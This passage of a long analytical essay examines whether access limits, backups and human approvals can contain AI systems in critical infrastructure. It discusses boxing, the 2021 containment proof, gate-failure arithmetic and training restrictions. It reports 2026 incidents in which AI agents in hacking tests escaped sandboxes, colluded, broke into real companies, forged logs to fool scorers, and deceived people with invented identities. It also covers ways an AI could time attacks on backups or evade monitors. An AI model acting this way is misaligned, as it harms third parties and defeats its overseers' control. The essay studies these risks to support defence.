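| ALEC model and New Hampshire H.B. 1124 | No | No | Not required, but a state may require one |

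These texts would allow a risk management policy without a fallback. A good policy might still include one, since operators can go further than the law requires.

### If the AI system works against the backup

Engineers usually design backups for accidents, so an AI system that acts against its operators could defeat them. Suppose a power station's backup controller is out of service for repairs ten days a year. A random fault has less than a 3% chance of falling on one of those days. An AI system with access to the repair schedule could wait for one of them, or choose the days itself if it also writes the schedule. This concern is realistic because asset management, the most common use of AI in the survey of grid operators, can include deciding when equipment needs repair.

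A second backup helps little if it runs the same software as the first, because an AI system that found one flaw could use it to disable both when they are most needed.

Supporters of backups can reply that a manual fallback lowers the switch-off cost whether the AI system has a bug, has been hacked or is pursuing a goal of its own, so the operator can take over without first working out which. In the earlier utility example, a backup that lets staff run 95% of the load by hand instead of 70% cuts the switch-off cost from $180 million to $30 million. This is less than the $50 million the manager expects to lose by waiting, so the manager would shut the system down.

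The reply depends on how likely the backup is to work. If it fails, staff again run 70% of the load and the cost is again $180 million. If the backup works with probability *q*, the expected switch-off cost in millions of dollars is 30*q* + 180(1 − *q*), or 180 − 150*q*.

| Chance that the backup works | Expected switch-off cost | Cheaper choice for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $37.5 million | Shut down |
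| 85% | $52.5 million | Wait |
| 50% | $105 million | Wait |
| 0% | $180 million | Wait |

*Calculated from the invented figures in the earlier example, with an expected loss of $50 million from waiting.*

Shutting the system down is cheaper only if the manager is at least about 87% sure that the backup will work. A utility might reasonably be that confident after a storm, but not after discovering that the AI system had access to the backup's settings. Even a backup that works half the time reduces the system's leverage, measured as how much more it costs to shut the system down than to leave it running, from $130 million to $55 million.

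To stay confident in its backup, an operator could put it on separate equipment that the AI system cannot reach, have people schedule the repairs, and run drills without warning. These precautions limit the AI's access, so an operator that relies on backups can let AI run much of the plant but has to keep it away from the backup.

Backups also protect better against an AI system that withholds a service than against one that damages equipment. If the system burns out a large transformer before staff take over, they can't run that transformer by hand, so the operator would still need independent relays and limits on what the system can command.

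A backup is useful even if operators never lose control of an AI system. Ice storms in February 2021 caused widespread failures on Texas's power grid and killed 246 people, by the official estimate that Mercatus cites. A utility that prepares to run without AI will often be better prepared for other emergencies, so legislators who disagree about the risk of losing control of AI could still support the same spending.

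A manual fallback needs enough workers to run it, as well as workers who have kept their skills. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a RAND commentary, Price (2026) warns that training and career paths for essential work could collapse if employers and governments assume permanent automation is imminent. As the title suggests, Price favours a reserve of critical workers. A utility, for example, could pay former operators to return for regular drills, much as an army pays its reservists.

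## The case that no access limit holds for long

An operator who keeps an AI system away from the backup is again relying on an access limit. Some researchers expect every such limit to fail against a sufficiently capable system, so restricting access would only delay it. They are mostly thinking of superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field.

The argument starts from the fact that the people who build a barrier have to anticipate every way past it, while the AI system only has to find one they missed. In *Option control*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says the strongest version assumes that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive advantage. If that is true, it makes little difference whether a utility requires one engineer or two to approve commands. Carlsmith calls this assumption a hypothesis,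 and nobody can test it until such an agent exists.

### Boxing and stunting

Bostrom made the best-known case against confinement, or "boxing", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which John Danaher summarises for IEET, a technology ethics institute. Boxing means restricting an AI system's contact with the world. Developers can restrict it physically, by giving the system no robotic arms or other equipment, or they can restrict information, in the extreme case by letting the system answer only "yes" or "no" to typed questions.

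Bostrom doubts that either physical boxes or boxes that restrict information are reliable. Designers can close only the channels they know about, and a physical box may have subtle weaknesses while giving them a false sense of security. If a box restricts information, the system might still trick the person at the other end. In a 2015 news report reposted in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), Bostrom doubted that anyone could keep a superintelligent genie "locked up in its bottle forever, or even for a short time".

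Stunting means weakening the system itself, with slow hardware, less memory or less data. Bostrom argues that too much stunting leaves just another dumb program, while too little may let the system overcome its handicaps. Withholding data may also fail, because a very intelligent system might infer a great deal from a few facts about, say, peptide chemistry.

The dilemma assumes that usefulness and danger increase together. That is plausible for a machine meant to make scientific discoveries, but much less so for a narrow program that balances a power grid. An operator could severely limit that program's abilities and still find it useful. The dilemma is more serious for an operator who wants a general assistant to negotiate with suppliers and handle emergencies nobody planned for.

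Bostrom also considers tripwires, which shut the project down if the system tries to escape, gains a worrying new ability or shows suspicious internal changes. He thinks they could help during development but that an advanced system might find an unexpected way around them. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, concludes that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, though stalling helps while people look for a better solution.

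Confinement may still be worthwhile. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, examined AI systems that only answer questions and found that even these pose considerable challenges. Armstrong (2013) agreed that people could fall for a trap or come to depend on the answers, but still considered such systems "strictly safer" than general ones and noted that developers can add further precautions.

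### Persuasion and useful advice

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to show that a human gatekeeper is a weak barrier. In two tests in 2002, he played an AI system in a private chat while another person played the gatekeeper. The rules required secrecy and a conversation of at least two hours, with $10 at stake in the first test and $20 in the second. Both gatekeepers let him out, though in later rounds the gatekeeper sometimes won.

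These tests are weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade staff at a substation to give it access. Nobody outside the chats can check what persuaded the gatekeepers, who had agreed to keep listening and had almost nothing to lose. An engineer at a substation, by contrast, can end a conversation or call a colleague. The tests do show that some people who are sure they will refuse can change their minds within hours, and a superintelligence could be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

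Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also have a long-standing argument that doesn't depend on the AI persuading anyone. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical AI that may talk only to a woman called Alice. She wants it to help her build technology that no human could invent. She has to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand, so the AI can in effect act in the world through her. They argue that an AI buried in concrete would be safe but useless, and that any channel that makes it useful also lets it influence the world. Their first answer today, however, is that companies won't box their models at all and are already connecting them to the internet.

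Suppose a utility asks an AI system to design new protection settings for the whole grid, and the design is too complicated for its engineers to check. If they install it, the AI will have determined how every relay behaves without having access to any of them. The usual limits on the commands an AI can send would not prevent this.

But the argument only shows that a useful system must have some influence, and not all influence is dangerous. A demand forecast influences the operator, but staff can compare it with actual demand the next day. The danger grows as the advice becomes harder to check. A utility could refuse to install anything its engineers can't verify, but it would lose some of the benefits that make people want superintelligence.

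### What the 2021 proof shows

The press sometimes presents a mathematical result as proof that containment is impossible. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) calls a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and allows it to act otherwise. The paper proves that no program can decide correctly in every case whether to stop the machine.

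The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker. Given any program and its input, it always correctly reports whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any harmless, isolated program *T* with an input *I*. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if and only if *T* finishes. The checker could therefore tell, for every *T* and *I*, whether *T* finishes or runs forever.
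4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs and inputs. The perfect checker therefore cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program. Checking the machine would then be as hard as checking every program.

The problem is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers every case correctly, but people can still answer particular cases. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made this objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), noting that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet there is a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves cited a problem that is also undecidable in general, the search for "busy beavers", the simple machines that write the most symbols before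 stopping. The five-state case was unsolved when they wrote, but an online collaboration settled it in 2024.

Their definition of containment is also stricter than a utility may need. It requires a strategy to block harmful actions and allow harmless ones, and telling them apart requires prediction. A one-way data link needs no prediction because it blocks all commands. It doesn't meet the definition, since it also stops harmless actions, but it does keep the AI system from opening a breaker. An engineer can inspect the hardware to check whether a signal can travel back over the link. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) restates the impossibility argument but notes that it covers only what programs do, not structural facts such as the size of a program's description.

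Caps avoid the problem in a similar way. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that no test works for every possible AI system, but argues that people can build systems from parts with proven properties. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes a filter that checks each output of a model and replaces any that fails with a safe one. This works for any model that is guaranteed to finish its calculation. The 5 MW cap on the grid battery is such a filter, since the controller only has to compare a number with a limit.

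The filter is only as good as its definition of harm, and a rule such as "never at the worst possible moment" is much harder to check than "no more than 5 MW". Melo and colleagues also warn that a guarantee about single outputs may not hold once the model runs in a loop as an agent, much as three permitted 5 MW commands could add up to a forbidden change of 15 MW.

CSER suggested that developers could build AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That looks less realistic now that AI agents routinely write and run code. The proof is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a perfect safety test for such agents, but a utility can't use it to estimate how likely a particular barrier is to fail. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in the best case people would have to accept an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero.

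### How small chances add up

Even a small chance of failure matters if an access limit has to hold for years. Suppose, using invented figures, that a limit has a 0.5% chance of failing in any given month. Its chance of lasting ten years (120 months) is 0.995¹²⁰, or about 55%, so it has about a 45% chance of failing at least once.

If an access gate has a 0.5% chance of failing each month, the first failure would take 200 months on average, or nearly 17 years. A manager could easily run the site for a decade without a failure and wrongly conclude that the gate is secure. If 100 sites each have a gate like this and the gates fail independently, the chance that at least one fails in any given month is 39%.

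Adding a second gate greatly reduces the risk if the two gates fail independently and the limit breaks only when both fail in the same month. The monthly chance is then 0.5% × 0.5%, or one in 40,000. Over ten years this comes to about 0.3%, which is about 1/150 of the risk with a single gate.

That figure assumes that staff find and repair a failed gate before the month ends, and that the two gates fail independently.

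| Arrangement | Chance that the way is open at some point in ten years |
|---|---|
| One gate | 45% |
| Two independent gates, each repaired within the month | 0.3% |
| Two independent gates, each failure unnoticed for a year | about 6% |
| Two independent gates, failures never noticed | 20% |
| Two gates repaired within the month, but one failure in ten affects both | about 6% |
| Two gates that always fail together | 45% |

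*Calculated from an invented failure chance of 0.5% a month for each gate.*

It is reasonable to assume that two gates fail independently when the cause is rust or a storm, but not when a capable adversary is working on them. An AI system that found the first gate open could leave it alone, report nothing and work on the second. It could also reuse what it had learned from the first, since the two may share software, a supplier or an administrator. To get the 0.3%, an operator needs gates that differ in all these respects, and frequent inspections by people who don't rely on the AI system's own reports.

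The monthly chance of failure may also change. If AI systems improve so quickly that this chance doubles every year, a single gate has an 85% chance of failing within five years, compared with 26% if the monthly chance stays constant. If operators fix weaknesses faster than AI systems find new ones, and the monthly chance halves every year, the gate has only about an 11% chance of ever failing. The claim that every limit eventually fails therefore depends on whether AI systems or operators improve faster. Pessimists have good reason to expect AI systems to improve faster if their abilities keep growing while a utility replaces its equipment every 20 years.

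### Using a flaw before people respond

After a gate fails, the AI system still has to discover the flaw, reach the equipment behind it and do serious harm before staff respond. Suppose that for each failure, the system has a 50% chance of discovering the flaw, a 40% chance of then reaching the equipment, and a 25% chance of then doing serious harm before staff respond. Only one failure in 20 then leads to harm, and the ten-year risk falls from 45% to about 3%. If a more capable system has a 90% chance at each step, the risk is about 35%. Operators have most control over the last step, because quick detection and a manual fallback help whatever the flaw was.

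Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater of RAND think the pessimists exaggerate what intelligence can do. They argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* that a superintelligence would still have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. A more intelligent system cannot send a signal through a cable that isn't there. They hypothesize that practical safeguards could protect critical infrastructure even against a superintelligence.

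The commentary *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* supports restricting AI access but finds the proposed safeguards weak. Human attackers have already defeated some of them, as when the Stuxnet computer worm reached equipment that was not connected to the internet. The necessary security reviews could also take years, which may be too slow if AI improves quickly. The commentary rates requiring several people to act together as more promising, but questions whether anyone could extend that protection to all the world's vulnerable equipment. Some barriers are strong because of physical limits, but a site may still fail to install them correctly.

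Delay can be valuable even if a limit eventually fails. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should postpone superintelligence while research makes it safer, counting only the interests of people alive today. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, provided it doesn't kill everyone. If *x* is the chance that it does, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. If safety research reduces the risk over time, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow.

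Bostrom's result depends heavily on leaving out future generations, who would lose everything in a catastrophe. But it suggests that a barrier can be useful without lasting forever. The 0.5% gate has a 74% chance of lasting five years. In Bostrom's model, though, waiting brings little benefit if safety research barely advances in the meantime.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky agree that confinement is unreliable but recommend different policies. In many of the cases he models, Bostrom favours developing highly capable AI quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on developing such AI.

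### Restraining training instead

People who expect access limits to fail have a strong reason to stop dangerous systems from being built at all. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments should at least keep that option open. It defines catastrophically dangerous systems broadly, including any that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop another system that could, or do either after modification.

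Barnett's main argument is that training a model is much easier to restrict than running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. Containing a dangerous model would therefore mean monitoring even small clusters, which Barnett says may be "prohibitively difficult". Deleting the model may not help either, because training creates many copies and the weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Even if a government destroyed every copy it had, it might be unable to prove this to a rival.

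Barnett therefore describes an international regime in which governments would prohibit any training run that used more than a set amount of computing. To enforce this, they would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track chip production so that new chips went only to those centres. Monitoring devices would check that nobody used the chips for prohibited training or tampered with the equipment. Governments would also restrict research that made the threshold less effective, such as work on training large models across many small clusters.

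Each country would need to verify that its rivals were complying. Inspectors could visit data centres. Satellite images, power use and supply records could help reveal hidden ones. If countries didn't trust monitoring devices, they could switch their chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it, though they would lose the benefits of using the chips. Barnett points to the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspections. He adds that enforcement might require military force in extreme cases.

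Barnett does not ask governments to impose all this immediately. For now, he wants them to locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location securely, and keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places. He also wants them to fund better monitoring, make developers report dangerous abilities, and begin exchanging information, especially between the United States and China. He recommends acting early because nobody knows how to recognise the point after which restraint becomes impossible.

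### A training limit also has to hold

Barnett's regime is itself a set of barriers that people would have to maintain for years, and he describes in detail how it could fail. Smugglers could hide chips, countries could refuse inspections, and voters could come to depend on AI. Better algorithms would also steadily weaken the threshold, because they reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. The estimates he cites for this reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year.

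Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today. After three years at the slower rate, about 370 chips could do the same job in the same time. At the faster rate, a single chip would be more than enough. Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* therefore calls for a ceiling that falls over the years. Barnett would also restrict the research, perhaps by regularly interviewing researchers about their work. That would become much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

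A training limit has practical advantages over access limits, because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and large data centres are hard to hide, while infrastructure operators would have to secure countless separate connections. But its failure could do more damage. If an access limit fails at one waterworks, the others may still be safe, whereas one secret training run could produce a model that anyone with a copy can run.

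The two kinds of limit also cover different systems. Barnett's regime would let people keep using existing models, which he does not consider catastrophically dangerous. Some of these models have broken into real outside systems during security tests. A utility that connected one to its controls would therefore still need access limits, even if no developer trained a more capable model.

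## Whether today's systems get past their limits

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered other organisations' real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. In such tests, a model typically has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Nobody designed the tests to study containment, but the incidents are good evidence on whether current models stay within the limits people set.

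### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet, and could reach only an internal service for installing software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had also reduced the safeguards it puts on released models, to measure what the models could do without them.

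Some agents turned the package service into a message board and found a previously unknown flaw in it that gave them internet access. They then got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk.

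The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Most agents had already worked out their flag without solving the task. But they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got it, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as out of scope but joined anyway because they expected it to help the group.

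OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a habit of cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Some agents dropped their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is close to what Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts, since access helps with many goals. But the agents' goals stayed narrow, and were mostly to pass a test.

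OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity then overloaded the package service, which failed on July 4. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

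### Four incidents with Claude

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three intrusions. The company found a fourth in August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

In all four cases, the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack, and the models ran without the anti-hacking filters that Anthropic puts on released models.

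Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a made-up company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, took credentials, got into a production database and deleted records. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real but assumed the exercise included it.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In the hour or so that the package was available, 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that the internet it could see was simulated.

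An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the fourth incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic judged that the three incidents it then knew about were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the models had mostly done what people asked under a false belief. It revised this view in September and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and were reckless about harm while pursuing the task.

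The revision rests partly on reruns, in which researchers returned Mythos 5 to a point in the original run, edited the evidence it saw and let it continue. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it kept attacking in most of its reruns. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned task or had tried to evade oversight.

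### Gemini and Muse Spark

The misconfigured tests behind the first three Claude incidents came from Irregular, a company that builds and runs security evaluations for several AI developers. In May 2026, during another Irregular test, Google's Gemini got into three companies' websites. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two, according to *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the model retrieved no information from the systems.

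Google says Gemini mistook the websites for part of the test and stopped each time it realised they belonged to real companies. Google called this "mistaken identity" and did not consider it misalignment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge and the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic initially gave a similar explanation for Claude but changed its mind after closer study, so Google's conclusion would be more convincing if a comparable analysis supported it.

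Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had also hacked another company. In its statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for the internet access and said that the model, Muse Spark, exploited a security vulnerability. The Information reported that the model also changed the hacked company's internal systems, according to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective. Google and Meta have publicly given much less detail than Anthropic, including about the instructions their models received.

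### Months without anyone noticing

| Intrusion | When it happened | When the developer found out |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Three other Claude models | From April 2026 | July 24, 2026 |
| Gemini | May 2026 | Late July 2026 |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | July 10 to 13, 2026 | July 20, 2026 |

These delays matter for anyone who relies on several barriers at once. In the earlier example with two independent gates, leaving each failure unnoticed for a year instead of repairing it within a month made an open path roughly 20 times as likely. Most of these failures lasted longer than a month, even though AI developers employ some of the world's best security engineers. Anthropic initially reached two of the first three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had detected anything.

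### What the cases show about limits

Claude was told that it had no internet access when it did. This statement described a limit without imposing one, so the Claude cases are a poor test of whether a model would obey a clear ban. When Anthropic's researchers added clues that the attack on the real company was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Some of OpenAI's agents, however, wrote that they were probably acting without authorisation and carried on. A utility should still tell an AI system plainly what it may not touch, but these cases support the Australian Signals Directorate's warning that agents may bypass such instructions.

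Configuration failed for a more ordinary reason: people believed a connection was closed, and nobody checked. The mistake affected several developers because they used the same contractor. This is another case of common-mode exposure, and a firm that installs AI systems at 50 waterworks could repeat one error at all of them. An operator can guard against this kind of error fairly easily by trying to reach the plant network from the AI system's machine before switching the system on, and again after every change.

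The OpenAI case is more worrying for operators because the sandbox did block direct access to the internet. The agents got out through the one service that OpenAI left open for a good reason, and they found another way through it after OpenAI repaired it. A utility that connects an AI system to its plant through a single software gateway has a similar setup. The gateway may stop ordinary attackers and still contain an undiscovered flaw.

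How often a model gets past its limits depends heavily on its task. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later recreated the situation with a task that had no permitted solution, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. For two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the figure was about 30%. An operator who relied on the one-in-23,500 rate could badly underestimate the risk if its own system received an impossible task, such as delivering 15 MW from a battery after half the cells have failed. Such a system needs an easy way to report that it can't do the job.

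Logs are also less reliable than they look. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had at some points made the record show a different command from the one they ran. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but such a record would also mislead engineers trying to reconstruct an accident. An operator should therefore keep its logs on equipment that the AI system cannot alter.

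No known case reached operational technology. The companies describe cases involving websites, databases, cloud servers and a software registry, but most of the victims are unnamed and outsiders cannot check what else those victims run. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), lawmakers warned that gaps in testing could let a future model compromise critical infrastructure. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of Congress cited the Hugging Face case when they introduced a bill on shutting models down.

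The cases also provide no evidence either way about physically separated equipment, because none of the models is known to have faced any. Every intrusion used an existing network path, and none of the methods the models used would send a command back through a one-way data link or override a hard-wired relay. However, Mythos 5's package reached 15 systems because their own software fetched and ran it. A malicious program could reach an isolated plant the same way if staff carry in updates from outside.

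### Attacks by people using AI

People have used AI to attack infrastructure. TechRadar described an advisory reporting that attackers used AI-generated scripts to target programmable logic controllers in the US energy, water and agricultural industries. The scripts greatly reduced the skill and time an attacker needs. The advisory recommends isolating the controllers from the internet and installing software updates promptly.

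The advisory calls the attacks "an evolution in threat actor capabilities". But some recent attacks on infrastructure may not have involved AI. In July, intruders attacked the operational technology of 30 community water systems in Minnesota. There were signs of Iranian involvement, but TechRadar does not link the attack to AI.

Ordinary precautions should still help, because attackers' AI agents mostly rely on the familiar techniques and known weaknesses that CISA described in November. Basic security practice remains the most effective response, according to the *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

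This is encouraging for supporters of access limits, and the Claude incidents are consistent with it, since the models mostly exploited weak passwords and similar basic faults. But an agency can only count attacks that someone noticed, and many of the intrusions Anthropic and Google reported went unnoticed for months. Good practice is also far from universal, as the default passwords at American water systems showed, and a small town's waterworks may have nobody responsible for changing them.

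The Hugging Face intrusion is the main exception, because installing software updates promptly cannot fix flaws that nobody knows about. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon. If they do, a criminal group could run such an attack on purpose, and good practice would probably prevent a smaller share of attacks.

### Persuading the people who hold permissions

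Every approval gate depends on someone who can say yes, so a persuasive AI system could get past one without hacking anything. Experiments on persuasion are much stronger evidence on this question than Yudkowsky's two games from 2002.

The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part in three experiments, which tested how far 19 language models could change their views on 707 political issues. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51% and better prompting by up to 27%, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

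People risk little by changing a political opinion, though, whereas an engineer who approves a dangerous command risks their career. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested a situation closer to the workplace in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sending 101 participants emails designed to make them click a link. Only 12% of recipients clicked the link in generic phishing emails, while 54% clicked when an AI system had researched and written the email for them, the same rate as for emails by human experts. With only about 25 people in each group, the true rates could easily be 20 points higher or lower. Clicking a link is also a much smaller step than approving a command to black out a city, but it may be enough to give an intruder the approver's password.

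In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so no model had to escape from anything. AISI lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run. Mythos 5 took the other 17, which implies that it took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

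In the most serious of these runs, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. On July 28, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped all the runs within an hour.

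AISI concluded that the agent deceived people to complete its task, without being told to. It cannot yet say how far the agent believed the people were real. One refusal shows that human approval can stop an agent, but not how often it would, and AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The invented identities also matter for the rule that two people must approve a dangerous action. If approvers know each other only through a screen, one AI system could pose as several colleagues who all agree. An operator can prevent this by requiring approvers to confirm in person or with physical keys.

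Replacing human approvers with several AI agents, as the Australian Signals Directorate suggests for moderate-stakes actions, would not remove the problem. At Hugging Face, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it recognised an action as unauthorised, and another that then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. A monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated.

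### What would settle the question

The 2026 cases don't show whether a capable model can get past the barriers around physical equipment, which infrastructure operators need to know. Researchers could test this on a replica of a utility, with real controllers and relays but no connection to a live grid or the internet. They would give an agent a task, place one kind of barrier in its way, and record whether it got through, how long that took, and when the staff noticed. Comparing a software gateway, a one-way link and an independent relay would show which barriers deserve the most trust.

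Such trials would need to separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was a simulation, so their behaviour there may not predict what they would do at a real plant. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by telling the agent to get past its limits. This measures ability, which depends less on whether the agent treats the plant as real, although a model could still hide what it can do. To measure tendency, researchers would give the agent ordinary work, include some impossible tasks, and compare runs with and without a clear ban.

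Testing a barrier also takes many runs. By the rule used earlier, 300 runs without a breach would put the breach rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Anthropic's incident runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. At 20 hours each, 300 runs would take 250 days on one replica, or 25 days on ten. The cost would be substantial for testing one barrier against one model, but small compared with the $180 million switch-off cost in the utility example.

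Human approvers need a separate trial. Control-room staff already practise on simulators, where researchers could mix requests from a persuasive AI system with genuine ones. Staff would give general consent but wouldn't be told which requests were which. Half the shifts might have one approver and half might have two who confirm through a separate channel. An operator would learn much more from the share of unsafe requests approved under each arrangement than from a survey of political opinions.

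Publishing the full results could show either side to be wrong. If agents told to break out failed hundreds of times to get past a one-way link, people who expect every limit to fail would have to explain what a smarter system would do differently. If the agents got through, or persuaded staff to let them through, supporters of access limits would have to give up on that barrier. Failed attempts would be evidence only about the models tested, so researchers would need to repeat the trial with each new generation.

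## Whether people keep the limits in place

Limits on an AI system's access can lapse without an attack. A utility may replace a one-way data link with an ordinary connection so that its AI system can send commands. A manager may remove a limit to save time, or staff may leave it in the written rules but stop applying it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument for expecting this. It argues that whole economies, cultures and states serve people's interests largely because they depend on people's work. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need staff, who can refuse an order. If AI does the work instead, that dependence disappears, and voting and consumer choice lose much of their force too. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as each company and government agency follows its own incentives.

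Competition is one of these incentives. A company that keeps strict human oversight is slower than a rival that doesn't, and may lose customers to it. Another incentive, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, underlies Price's warning about training. A utility that expects AI to run its control room in five years has little reason to train new operators today.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more people give up by keeping a limit, the stronger their incentive to get around it, and countries that keep their limits may fall behind countries that don't.

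The argument applies more to services whose providers compete. A water company usually has no rival in its area, so it won't lose customers by keeping an approval gate, though a regulator might press it to cut costs. Battery owners who trade power do have rivals, and so do food wholesalers, who work on thin margins with goods that spoil. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, limits are likely to lapse first in those businesses. Laws on AI in infrastructure also leave out food more often than any other sector.

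### Objections to the argument

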